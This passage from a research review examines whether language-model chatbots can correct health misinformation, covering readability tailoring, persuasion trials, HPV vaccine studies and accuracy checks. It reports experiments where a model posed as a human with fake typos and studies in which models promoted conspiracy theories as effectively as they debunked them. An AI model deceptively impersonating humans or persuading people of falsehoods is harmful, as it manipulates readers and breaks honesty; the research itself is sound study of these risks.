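| | Prompt and retrieval | 0.55 | 1.23 | 0.70 | 87% |
| | Controlled-Literacy | 0.73 | 2.06 | 0.74 | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Prompt only | 0.58 | 8.55 | 0.64 | 54% |
| | Prompt and retrieval | 0.44 | 9.02 | 0.41 | 66% |
| | Controlled-Literacy | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 71% |

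Controlled-Literacy made every model more polite and more accurate, but it did not always bring the text closer to the target range. The paper describes it as best on every measure for Qwen, although its table shows that Qwen missed the range by more after training. The problem was worst for low-literacy readers, who most need simple language. For them, Qwen's average distance from the range rose from 0.37 points with a prompt to 2.09 with the full system. The smallest model benefited most, but 29% of its replies still contained false or misleading statements, and simple wording would make those statements easier to absorb.

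### How far simulated readers can be trusted

The preference scores in the table come from GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied half of the training reward. A high score may therefore mean that the model learned to write what GPT-4o-mini rates highly. Even on this measure, the full system did not improve Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 0.74 against 0.75 for a simple prompt.

The scores also hardly vary. Every reply that the trained Llama 3.1 8B wrote for high-literacy readers scored exactly 0.75, which corresponds to a rating of 4 if the researchers converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 in the usual way. The method learns only from differences between the four replies to the same post, so when their ratings were identical, readability alone would have guided the model.

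Six people, two from each literacy level, checked the simulated ratings on 50 posts. Their ratings had correlations of 0.61 to 0.68 with GPT-4o-mini's, where 1 is a perfect match. This is reasonable agreement, but the six people rated replies that the smallest model had written from a prompt, not the trained system's output. Nobody tested whether readers understood the replies or changed their beliefs.

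The simulated readers' scores suggest that a reply is less well received when its difficulty is far from the reader's level. Low-literacy readers gave the trained system's simplest replies 0.74 and its most difficult ones 0.62, while high-literacy readers gave them 0.61 and 0.75. Medium-literacy readers slightly preferred the simplest replies to those written for them. If the system doesn't know who is reading, a plain version with a link to more detail looks like a sensible default. Letting readers choose a version also avoids having to infer their literacy from how they write.

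### Early attempts to use opinions and demographics

In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer a vaccine concern by connecting it to an opinion the reader already held. One example answered a worry about side effects by appealing to the reader's strong support for the military. Their dataset, TailorCGO, contains 22,400 such replies from six models.

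A good reply had to answer the concern fully, refer to the opinion, accept the opinion as true, connect it meaningfully to the answer, and be stronger because it included the opinion. Accepting the opinion is harmless when it expresses a value, such as respect for soldiers, but it would be a serious mistake if the opinion were that drug companies hide the harm their vaccines do. A system that uses common ground therefore has to check whether the opinion makes a factual claim.

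Annotators rated GPT-4-Turbo's replies as the best tailored. The researchers also read 700 of the replies and found clear failures in 3%, most often because the model had pretended to be a person. These results show that models could do the task in 2024, but not whether common ground changes readers' minds about vaccines.

In *MisinfoEval*, Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024) personalised explanations of why news headlines were true or false. They gave GPT-4 the reader's education, gender, race, age and politics, and told it to appeal to that kind of person. On a four-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated explanations that closely matched them 2.98 and generic ones 2.71. *Generative AI in the era of 'alternative facts'* (Ghassemi, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also analysed how people could misuse such personalisation.

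Participants who saw matching explanations were also better at telling true headlines from false ones, but only compared with people whose explanations targeted someone else. Some of the difference may therefore come from mismatched explanations making people worse at the task. Each explanation came with a label stating whether the headline was true, so participants could answer correctly by repeating the label.

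Personalisation can make an explanation worse. In one example, the headline claimed that special forces had arrested Anthony Fauci, then a senior US health official. The generic explanation said directly that they had not. For an "uneducated" young conservative man, GPT-4 wrote that there was no evidence and added, "Don't believe everything you read on the internet, mate." This version replaced a specific fact with general advice that could easily sound condescending.

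### Why studies of identity disagree

Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. The first, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had GPT-4 argue against Americans' views on immigration (1,862 people) or on politics in schools (1,819 people). Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had written using details such as their religion, income, occupation and party. Both kinds of message moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with a control group, and the personalised one had no clear advantage. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points but could have missed a smaller one.

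In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate GPT-4 or another person in short written exchanges. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics, the odds that the opponent would agree more with its side were 81.2% higher than in a debate between two people without this information. Setting ties aside, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812).

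The 81.2% figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of personalisation. Without personal information, GPT-4 had odds 21.9% higher than a human opponent, a difference that could be chance. The gain from personalisation is the ratio between the two results:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49, or about 49% higher odds

This is still a large gain, but the evidence for it is weaker. Each GPT-4 group had only 150 people, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if personalisation had no effect.

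Differences in the generic messages may explain much of the disagreement. Argyle and colleagues compared personalisation with a full message that GPT-4 had written to be as persuasive as possible. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so information about its opponent may have helped it choose which argument to use. Participants in the debates also had to defend an assigned side, and in every group except the one facing a personalised GPT-4, they tended to move towards that side. This weak baseline left more room for personalisation to help.

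Lu (2025), in *Generative AI for vaccine misbelief correction*, ran the most relevant experiment for vaccines, randomly assigning 1,435 US adults to read one of four messages. AI-generated corrections aimed at extraverts reduced false beliefs about as much as a high-quality generic correction, and worked particularly well for more extraverted people, but did not improve general attitudes to vaccination. Corrections aimed at people with pseudoscientific beliefs were ineffective, and sometimes made those with strong beliefs more negative about vaccines. The generic correction came from a real source while AI wrote the targeted ones, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of targeting.

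Tailoring a message to extraverts can mean changing its tone but not its facts, while a message about a pseudoscientific belief has to address the belief itself. This difference may explain why the message for extraverts worked and the other did not, and it suggests caution with readers whose identity is closely tied to distrust of medicine.

The debate format explains less than it seems to. Argyle and colleagues also tested a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 had the participants' details, and it persuaded people no better than the single generic message. They didn't test the same conversation without the details, so personalisation might still have made it more persuasive. But in the election conversations Hopkins and colleagues studied, tailoring to values did no better than tailoring the information.

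The strength of people's opinions could matter too. In the debates, personalised GPT-4 had a clear advantage over a human opponent on topics where opinions were weak or moderate. On topics where opinions were strong, its odds were an estimated 64.2% higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 14.7% lower to 216.1% higher. The data are too imprecise to show whether personalisation works less well for people with firm views, who are the hardest audience for a vaccine rebuttal.

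*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) offers only limited help in choosing between these explanations. It combined 12 comparisons of models with human persuaders, and only one of them, from the debates, involved personalisation. The choice of model, the format and the subject together accounted for about 82% of the variation between results, but with so few comparisons, such a close fit could be partly due to chance.

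### Ratings and behaviour can point in different directions

Studies also disagree because they measure different things. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed Americans short appeals from six cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 or human writers had tailored some appeals to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Other appeals were generic or deliberately tailored to the wrong kind of reader. The table shows the results of the second experiment, which had 642 participants.

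| Appeal | Persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's appeals (1–7) | Share of bonus given, all appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4.94 | 11.1% |
| Correctly personalised | 4.93 | 13.7% |
| Wrongly personalised | 4.55 | 11.0% |

Readers rated correctly personalised appeals no better than generic ones, and wrongly personalised appeals worse. Correct personalisation did increase donations, though, and wrong personalisation raised no less than the generic appeal. The increase may not be reliable, because it was not significant in the first experiment, which had 658 people. The mistakes were also extreme. An older, religious, conservative man might see an appeal written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman, whereas a real system would more often get one or two details wrong.

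Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) relied entirely on ratings in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. They had Llama 2 write replies to toxic political comments on Reddit, sometimes giving it earlier messages from the conversation and ten of the user's previous posts. Almost 4,800 people rated the replies. Those who saw only the comment and the reply rated replies written with this extra context as more suitable and more likely to persuade the comment's author. These replies were also longer, averaging 74 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 56, which may have improved their ratings.

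Four other versions did worse than the generic replies. One of them received the same context, but the researchers had also fine-tuned it on Reddit conversations and examples of counterspeech. In 90.6% of its replies, it made no recognisable attempt to moderate the discussion. The original model never failed in this way, so the fine-tuning caused the problem. This version had ranked among the best on automatic scores, which is another reason not to choose a tailoring method by similarity scores.

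The raters judged whether a reply would persuade someone else. Cima and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment by Bär and colleagues that measured how users behaved after receiving a reply. In that experiment, replies fitted to the hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

A model told to use a reader's details will usually use them, even when they are wrong or irrelevant, so extra information can make a rebuttal worse. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation helps and by how much, rather than whether it can help at all. For health rebuttals, the possible gain from tailoring to a reader's identity looks small when the generic reply is already good, and collecting the data creates risks, so it is better to start with the reader's concern and reading level.

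### Two versions of the HPV reply

For a worried parent with low health literacy, the system could write:

> It makes sense to worry about this. The HPV shot probably does not make it harder to get pregnant. A health research group called Cochrane found this in 2025. A US study did find fewer pregnancies in women who got the shot. But the journal took that study back because its math had big flaws. A nurse or doctor can tell you more.

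For a reader who distrusts drug companies, it could write:

> Drug companies do make money from vaccines, so it is reasonable to ask who paid for the evidence. You can check the claim about infertility separately. A 2018 US study linked the HPV vaccine to fewer pregnancies, but the journal retracted it because of serious statistical flaws. A 2025 Cochrane review found that the vaccine probably does not raise the risk of infertility. The review lists its funding and its authors' interests, so you can check both before deciding how far to trust it.

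| Part of the reply | Worried parent | Reader who distrusts drug companies | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Acknowledges the worry | Acknowledges the profit motive | Yes |
| Wording | "Shot", "get pregnant" | "Vaccine", "infertility" | Yes, if the meaning stays the same |
| Funding | Leaves it out | Tells the reader where to look | Yes |
| Next step | Ask a nurse or doctor | Check the funding and interests | Yes |
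| The US study | Fewer pregnancies among vaccinated women | Same | No |
| The retraction | The journal withdrew the study over statistical flaws | Same | No |
| Cochrane's finding | The vaccine "probably" does not raise the risk | Same | No |

Both versions can be written without knowing the reader's age, politics or personality. The second addresses distrust that the reader has expressed and concedes only the part that is true. It does not concede that the makers rushed the vaccine out, and it contains no appeal to trust them.

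The parent's version has a Flesch score of about 81, just inside the target range for readers with low health literacy. Deleting "probably" would raise the score to about 83 but overstate Cochrane's finding. Simpler words can also change the meaning. Doctors usually define infertility as failing to conceive after a year of trying, so "harder to get pregnant" is closer to Cochrane's finding than "unable to have children". A system should write both versions from the same list of checked facts, then compare each reply with that list.

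## Testing whether rebuttals change beliefs, intentions and behaviour

Both versions of the HPV reply match the evidence, but only a test on people can show whether a parent who reads one stops believing the infertility claim or books a vaccination. Most of the relevant randomised trials have tested conversations in which a model argues against a person's view for several minutes, not single replies. Chatbots have regularly done better than no message or a chat about something else, but seldom much better than a good leaflet, and there is little evidence that they get more people vaccinated.

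### Changes in belief

The best-known early study of corrective conversations, published by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in *Science* in 2024, was about conspiracy theories. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises the design. In two experiments, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it, then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot that either challenged the theory or discussed an unrelated topic. According to *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), the chatbot's instructions included the person's theory, reasons and strength of belief, so it could answer the person's own argument. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

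The 20% is a relative reduction, so someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would end at 64 and still lean towards believing the theory.

Only about 8% of the theories in that study were about health. The most common subject was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, in which few people now have a personal stake. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) therefore applied the method to COVID-19. The 554 British and American participants had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, and each described a conspiracy theory they believed. After three rounds of debate with Claude Sonnet 4, people who knew they were talking to an AI were 7.1 points less confident in their theory. A control group, which talked to the model about the fire department, became 0.8 points more confident.

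The difference of 7.9 points is modest. In the AI group, 12% of participants dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group. At that rate, about nine people would need to have the conversation for one more to move from belief to doubt. The researchers measured beliefs only straight after the debate, so the study can't show how long the change lasted.

*Tailored Dialogues with Large Language Models to Counter Health Misconceptions*, a conference abstract by Zhang, Cheung and Cheng in Hong Kong, reports much larger changes. The trial included 292 people aged 18 to 40 in Britain and the United States. Half discussed a health misconception they held with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the others talked to it about AI ethics in education. Agreement with the misconception fell by 47% and confidence in it by 37%. These are relative reductions without starting scores,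 so they can't be converted into points and compared directly with the COVID-19 result. Some of the gap may also come from the kind of belief, since a myth picked up casually is probably easier to correct than a theory based on distrust of governments and drug companies.

### When people think they are talking to a human

Ballot and colleagues told a third group that they were debating a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Claude wrote these replies too, and a second copy of the model rewrote both groups' replies in a more human tone. The researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make the deception convincing. Confidence fell by 13.8 points compared with the control group, nearly twice the effect under the AI label.

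The researchers had expected the opposite, because people might worry less about losing face in front of a machine. But participants rated the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom than the supposed human. An earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues, on conspiracy theories in general, found no meaningful difference between the two labels. People may be warier of AI when the subject is health, or attitudes to chatbots may have worsened between the two experiments.

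The researchers also weakened the comparison by removing 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in that group. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade in general, and similar people remained in the AI group. The removed and remaining participants had similar starting beliefs, ages and education, but they could have differed in how suspicious they were. A developer who does not intend to deceive users should plan for the smaller effect.

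### Claims that nobody can yet refute

False claims often spread in a health emergency before scientists have the evidence to answer them. The closest test of this problem comes from politics. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses included 472 people in the first and 1,042 in the second, all of whom held conspiratorial beliefs about the event. Some debated those beliefs with a Gemini model, some debated whether cats or dogs make better companions, and others read a list of 15 fact-checked points about the event.

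| Comparison | Reduction in belief, Trump (points) | Reduction in belief, Kirk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate about the theory, compared with cats or dogs | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Debate about the theory, compared with the list of facts | 5.6 | 6.5 |

The list had very little effect, probably because the same 15 points could not address everyone's theory. When almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, the model relied less on facts and more often urged caution, asked what evidence would change the person's mind and recommended credible sources. The researchers didn't vary these techniques at random, so the experiment cannot show which worked. Still, it suggests that a chatbot can weaken an unfounded belief by explaining that nobody knows the answer yet, which would be the honest reply to many claims early in an outbreak.

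The follow-up surveys asked about other events, not the original belief. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had debated their theory were less likely to think the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the debate made no clear difference to beliefs about a later church shooting.

### Why similar changes can have different effect sizes

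Ballot and colleagues report an effect size of 0.63 and call it substantial beside the average of 0.40 for ordinary corrections of health misinformation. But *d* depends on which standard deviation the researchers divide by. Their figure matches the spread of people's changes in confidence, which was about 12.5 points:

7.88 ÷ 12.5 = 0.63

Costello and colleagues divided their reductions of 7.0 and 7.5 points by the spread of starting scores, which was 18 to 20 points, and got effect sizes of only 0.38 and 0.37. If starting scores in the COVID-19 experiment had a similar spread, its effect size calculated the same way would be about 0.4, no larger than that of the average written correction. Changes in points are therefore a better first comparison than values of *d*.

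### Conversation against a fact sheet

A chat about an unrelated topic is a weak control, and some trials have used health information instead. In *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, Hornsey, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT against a myth-busting fact sheet in 743 people who were sceptical about vaccines.

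ChatGPT reduced people's confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and their intention to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine by 4.3%. The fact sheet reduced each by less than 1.9%. But both lowered agreement with COVID-19 vaccine misinformation by more than 6%, so the chatbot had no obvious advantage in correcting specific falsehoods. Neither changed scepticism about vaccines in general. ChatGPT also had a limited effect on people who distrusted institutions, and its effect on intention to refuse had weakened a month later.

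### Changes in intention

*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test for the HPV example, with official leaflets as a strong control. It randomised 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children were old enough for the HPV vaccine but had not had it, or who did not know whether their children had. One group got no message, and another read 589 to 680 words of public health material from their own country's government. The other two groups talked to GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The chatbot wrote in its default style for one of these groups, and in a conversational tone with at most three sentences per message for the other. Parents had to spend at least three minutes on the material or the conversation.

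The parents then rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within 12 months. ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports that the average before the trial was 27.4 out of 100. The table shows effect sizes compared with no message.

| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official materials | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
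| Default chatbot | 0.48 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Conversational chatbot | 0.33 | 0.11 | No clear effect |

The official materials initially raised intention by 13.5 points compared with no message. The default chatbot did about as well, while the conversational one scored 5.1 points lower than the materials. By day 45, the materials' advantage over no message had shrunk to 5.9 points, but it was the only effect still clearly present.

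The small effect of the conversational chatbot at 15 days may be due to chance, because the default chatbot had done better at first. The effect also does not appear in the trial's preprint, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 930 of the parents.

Nobody has tested why the leaflet's effect lasted longer. One possible reason is that a leaflet covers several concerns, while each chatbot had instructions about the parent's main one. The 45-day result also doesn't prove that the leaflet was better than the default chatbot. The leaflet had a clear effect and the chatbot didn't, but the difference between their effects may still be unclear.

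The trial may also overstate how well the leaflet would work in practice. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026), Sehgal acknowledges that hesitant parents might not choose to spend three minutes on a government web page. The trial therefore shows what happens when people read the leaflet, but provides less evidence about how many would read it at home.

### How a gain of 9.7 points becomes 1.7

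A larger American trial had three groups, so one can calculate how much the choice of control affects the result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports on 7,368 people recruited in October 2025 who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. One group talked to GPT-4 Turbo about the HPV vaccine, another read a CDC brochure, and the third talked to the model about something unrelated. Before and afterwards, everyone rated their intention to vaccinate a son and a daughter.

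| | Sons | Daughters |
|---|---|---|
| HPV conversation, compared with unrelated chat | 9.73 points | 7.72 points |
| Brochure, compared with unrelated chat | 8.04 points | 5.51 points |
| HPV conversation, compared with brochure | 1.69 points | 2.21 points |

The last row is the first minus the second. For sons:

9.73 − 8.04 = 1.69

The brochure alone produced 83% of the almost ten-point gain in the first row, so reporting only that row would overstate the chatbot's effect. The differences in the last row could be due to chance (*p* = 0.268 for sons and 0.120 for daughters).

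This does not prove that the conversation and the brochure work equally well. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference, calculated from the *p* values, are roughly −1.3 to 4.7 points for sons and −0.6 to 5.0 for daughters. If the true advantage for sons were 1.7 points, a trial of this design would need about 47,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A health agency would have to decide whether a gain that small was worth the cost of running a chatbot.

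An earlier version of the preprint was more favourable to the chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues cite it as finding that the conversation beat the CDC brochure by 4 points for sons and 3.5 for daughters. That version appeared while they were collecting their own data in spring 2025, so the later figures come from a new sample. In the earlier version, parents had to spend only one minute with the brochure but talked to the chatbot for 12 minutes on average. The new intervals include the old estimates, so the two sets of results are statistically compatible, but the larger and more recent sample gives less reason to prefer the chatbot.

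An average can also hide differences between individuals. In the new sample, the conversation was more likely than the brochure to raise someone's intention by over 30 points. The researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the data, so another trial would need to confirm it. If the pattern holds, a chatbot might suit a minority of parents whose questions a brochure does not answer.

### A case where model-written text did better

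Official health material is not always as effective as messages from a language model. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never had bowel cancer screening. They compared a neutral text, an expert-written summary for patients, a single message from GPT-4.1 and a conversation with it. GPT-4.1 tailored both the message and the conversation to details such as the participant's age and gender.

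Intention to take a stool test rose by 13.8 points with the chatbot, 12.9 with the single message and 7.5 with the expert summary, all compared with the neutral text. Neither AI version raised intention to have a colonoscopy more than the summary did. The summary came from a medical journal's explanation of screening guidelines, so it may have been less persuasive than the government material on HPV, which is meant to encourage vaccination. The researchers did not measure whether participants went for screening.

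People spent three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the single message, but the results did not clearly differ. Before running an extra analysis to test whether the two were equivalent, the researchers decided to treat a difference of up to 4.3 points on the stool-test scale as negligible. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3.1 to 4.8, just beyond that limit, so they could not conclude that the two were equivalent. A developer could still reasonably start with the single message, which is quicker to read and easier to check before anyone sees it.

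### Changes in behaviour

The strongest evidence that a chatbot built on a language model can change behaviour comes from schools in China. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly split 180 school classes in half. Parents of girls in one half could use an HPV chatbot for two weeks, while the other parents received only the usual local promotion. The chatbot combined GPT-4 with retrieval from a library of checked information, including answers to rumours and details of where to book vaccination. The analysis covered 2,671 parents.

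| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot | Usual promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% (17 girls) | 0.1% (1 girl) |
| Appointment booked | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Either of these | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Parent consulted a health professional | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate | 70.9% | 68.1% |

The headline result, 7.1% against 1.8%, consists mostly of booked appointments. The researchers confirmed vaccinations from official records but relied on parents to report bookings. By these figures, the chatbot led to about one extra vaccination or booking for every 19 parents, but only one extra completed vaccination for every 80. Two weeks was a short time to get vaccinated, especially since the vaccine version most parents preferred was scarce and they could wait six months or more for it.

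Willingness to vaccinate, which started at 74.3% in the chatbot group and 72.1% in the other, fell slightly in both. Parents' ability to recognise rumours rose from 2.5 to 2.7 out of 4 with the chatbot and stayed at 2.4 without it. A plausible explanation is that the chatbot helped parents who were already willing to vaccinate act on that willingness, but persuaded few of the others.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the reminders to use it. Coordinators sent parents the link every four days, which Hou and colleagues acknowledge could have increased interest in vaccination. A group that received the same reminders with a link to a leaflet would have shown how much the conversation added. About 19% of parents in each group were also missing from the final analysis.

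Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in reported HPV vaccination after 15 or 45 days with either the chatbots or the official materials, and no increase in clicks on a link for scheduling an appointment. These results count against a large effect, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest one. Detecting the difference in completed vaccinations seen in China would take roughly 700 people in each group, and this trial had about 325.

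Practical help may matter more than the quality of the argument. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 374 people in Hong Kong aged 65 or over, who could get the vaccine free. For one group, a chatbot asked once a month for four months whether they planned to get vaccinated. It sent videos to those who were undecided or unwilling. It gave those who were ready the details of nearby hospitals and asked them to choose a time and place. The comparison group got a standard video of the same length, also through a chatbot.

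A year after the last session, 29.4% of the first group had received the vaccine, compared with 18.7% of the second, and everyone counted as vaccinated provided a receipt. That is about one extra vaccination for every nine people. The trial supports repeated, practical contact. It provides no direct evidence about rebuttals written by a language model, because the chatbot followed fixed rules and found its answers by matching keywords in a database.

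### Why the trials disagree

The next table sets the main trials side by side. "Result" means the chatbot's result relative to the comparison listed.

| Trial | Comparison | Time with the chatbot | Main result measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot and colleagues | Unrelated chat | Three rounds | Immediately | Belief 7.9 points lower |
| Costello and colleagues | List of facts | About 7 minutes | Immediately | Belief 5.6 and 6.5 points lower |
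| *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* | CDC brochure | A brief conversation | Immediately | Intention 1.7 and 2.2 points higher, not clearly different |
| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV | Official materials | About 5 minutes (default version) | Immediately, with follow-ups to 45 days | No better, and worse for the conversational version |
| Sehgal and colleagues, bowel cancer | Expert summary | About 6.5 minutes | Immediately | Stool-test intention about 6 points higher |
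| Hou and colleagues | Usual promotion | About 3 minutes per session | After two weeks | 7.1% vaccinated or booked, against 1.8% |

The strength of the control explains much of the pattern. The chatbot's advantage is easiest to find when it is compared with an unrelated chat, and tends to shrink when it is compared with material that addresses the same concerns. The list of facts in the assassination experiments is only a partial exception, because it described the event without answering each person's theory.

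Differences in time spent are harder to interpret. Parents spent about 70 seconds longer with the default HPV chatbot than with the official materials, yet the chatbot did no better. In the earlier version of the brochure trial, the gap was several minutes. Longer use is an advantage if people willingly spend more time talking to a chatbot than reading, but if they do so only because a survey pays them, the trial overestimates what the chatbot would achieve on a public website.

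Measuring beliefs immediately after a rebuttal can overstate its lasting effect, because effects fade. People who rate a belief, hear it challenged and rate it again minutes later may also guess which answer the researchers want. Sehgal and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by leaving at least a week between the first survey and the conversation about HPV. Costello and colleagues cite earlier research in which such guessing was not a serious problem in anonymous online experiments. A later survey that does not mention the conversation would help show whether guessing affects the results.

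A trial can look like a success on one outcome and a failure on another. Hornsey and colleagues changed specific beliefs but not general scepticism, and Hou and colleagues increased bookings without increasing willingness. A chatbot that corrects the infertility claim might not reduce a parent's distrust of drug companies, and the parent might have other reasons not to vaccinate.

The trials also differed in setting and audience. Nearly three-quarters of the parents in the Chinese trial were willing to vaccinate at the start, and schools introduced them to the chatbot. Parents in the American, British and Canadian trial came from an online survey panel and started with an average intention to vaccinate of 27 out of 100. Information about appointments could help the first group much more than the second. A clinic can't predict its own results from either trial without knowing which kind of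 parent it serves.

None of these trials used the models available in late 2026. Newer models may produce better arguments, but these would not remove the cost of a vaccine or make parents read a message.

### Whether the chatbots kept to the facts

A chatbot can succeed in a trial while giving some participants false information. Several teams therefore checked what their models wrote.

In the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues, a clinician judged all 50 sampled replies accurate and appropriate. The sample came only from replies that another model had rated high in evidence-based information, so it may not represent the rest. Even in a representative sample, finding no errors in 50 replies would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. In the bowel cancer trial, two clinicians each reviewed 50 different texts and found no errors.

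*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a much larger check, in which a separate AI model with web search examined all 15,559 claims from the conversations. It rated 0.4% of them medically inaccurate, or about 62 claims. This is a low rate for each claim, but a conversation contains several. With ten claims and independent errors, the chance of at least one inaccurate claim is:

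1 − 0.996¹⁰ = 0.039, or about 4%

The most obvious failure came in the experiment on Charlie Kirk's death, where the model wrongly told participants in 34 conversations that he had not been murdered. The killing had happened only days earlier, so the model could not have learned of it in training. A health chatbot could make the same kind of mistake about a new outbreak or a vaccine that regulators have just withdrawn. The researchers rightly kept these conversations in their main analysis, since real users would also encounter such errors.

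### What a sound trial needs

To test a reply to the HPV post, researchers should recruit parents who at least half believe that the vaccine causes infertility. They could randomly assign each parent to an unrelated text, the best official leaflet on the subject, a single model-written reply, or a conversation with the model. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the conversation was necessary.

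A before-and-after comparison needs a control group to show whether a conversation changed people's beliefs. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* (Lu and colleagues, 2026), 149 American students used ChatGPT to evaluate information about flu vaccines. Their misconceptions fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a seven-point scale. The study had no control group, so answering the same questions twice could explain some or all of the drop. Only 149 of the 217 students who opened the study finished it, and those who left may have reacted differently.

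People also drop out of some groups more often than others. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the debate about their theory, compared with three who left the chat about cats and dogs and none of those given the list of facts. If the most irritated participants leave, the chatbot looks more persuasive than it was. Researchers should follow up everyone they randomised where possible, and otherwise test how the result changes under different assumptions about the missing people. Costello and colleagues ran such a test by assuming that those who left had not changed their minds.

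The trial should separately measure belief in the infertility claim, related beliefs, intention to vaccinate and actual vaccination. A survey after one or two months would show whether the effect lasted, but researchers should wait longer to check vaccination records, at least until families have had a realistic chance to get an appointment.

Detecting a change in behaviour also requires many more participants than detecting a change in belief. If 5% of children in the leaflet group would get the vaccine and the chatbot could raise this to 7%, a trial would need about 2,200 families in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If researchers assign whole classes or clinics to each group, the trial needs more families, because those in the same place tend to behave alike.

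Equal reading times allow a fair comparison of content, but they don't show whether people would choose to use the material. A second trial could send parents a link to either the leaflet or the chatbot, with the same number of reminders, and let them stop whenever they liked. The analysis should include everyone who received a link, even those who never opened it. The researchers should publish their main outcome and analysis plan beforehand, and have someone outside the team check a random sample of complete conversations for errors.

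## Testing whether the same methods spread misinformation

In the trials of rebuttals, models argued for the accurate side, so a good result could mean that the evidence persuaded people or that a language model can argue well for almost anything. A reversal test, in which the same model argues both for and against a false claim, can separate these explanations. In one such test on conspiracy theories, most of the models were about as effective at strengthening belief as at weakening it. Telling a model to stay truthful made it much less effective at strengthening belief but barely changed how well it weakened belief.

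### How a reversal test works

A reversal test keeps the model and the kind of participant the same and changes only the side the model takes. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. The procedure had six steps:

1. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for believing and doubting it.
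2. They rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75.
3. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that would argue for the theory or against it. The model's instructions were otherwise the same.
4. The participant and the model talked, typically for five to ten minutes, and the participant rated the theory again.
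5. Automated tools judged whether the model had argued for its assigned side and how many of its factual claims were false.
6. Participants who had heard the case for the theory learned that the model might have lied to them. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and they gave a final rating.

Using unsure participants allows debunking and promotion to be compared in the same kind of audience. Committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways, so a test that debunked theories to believers and promoted them to sceptics could not separate the effect of the argument from that of the audience. Someone who starts near 50 also has about as much room to move up as down.

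The main result is a difference between two averages, which can be called the truth advantage:

truth advantage = average fall when the model argues against the theory − average rise when it argues for it

A positive number means that the method favours accuracy, and zero means that it works equally well in both directions.

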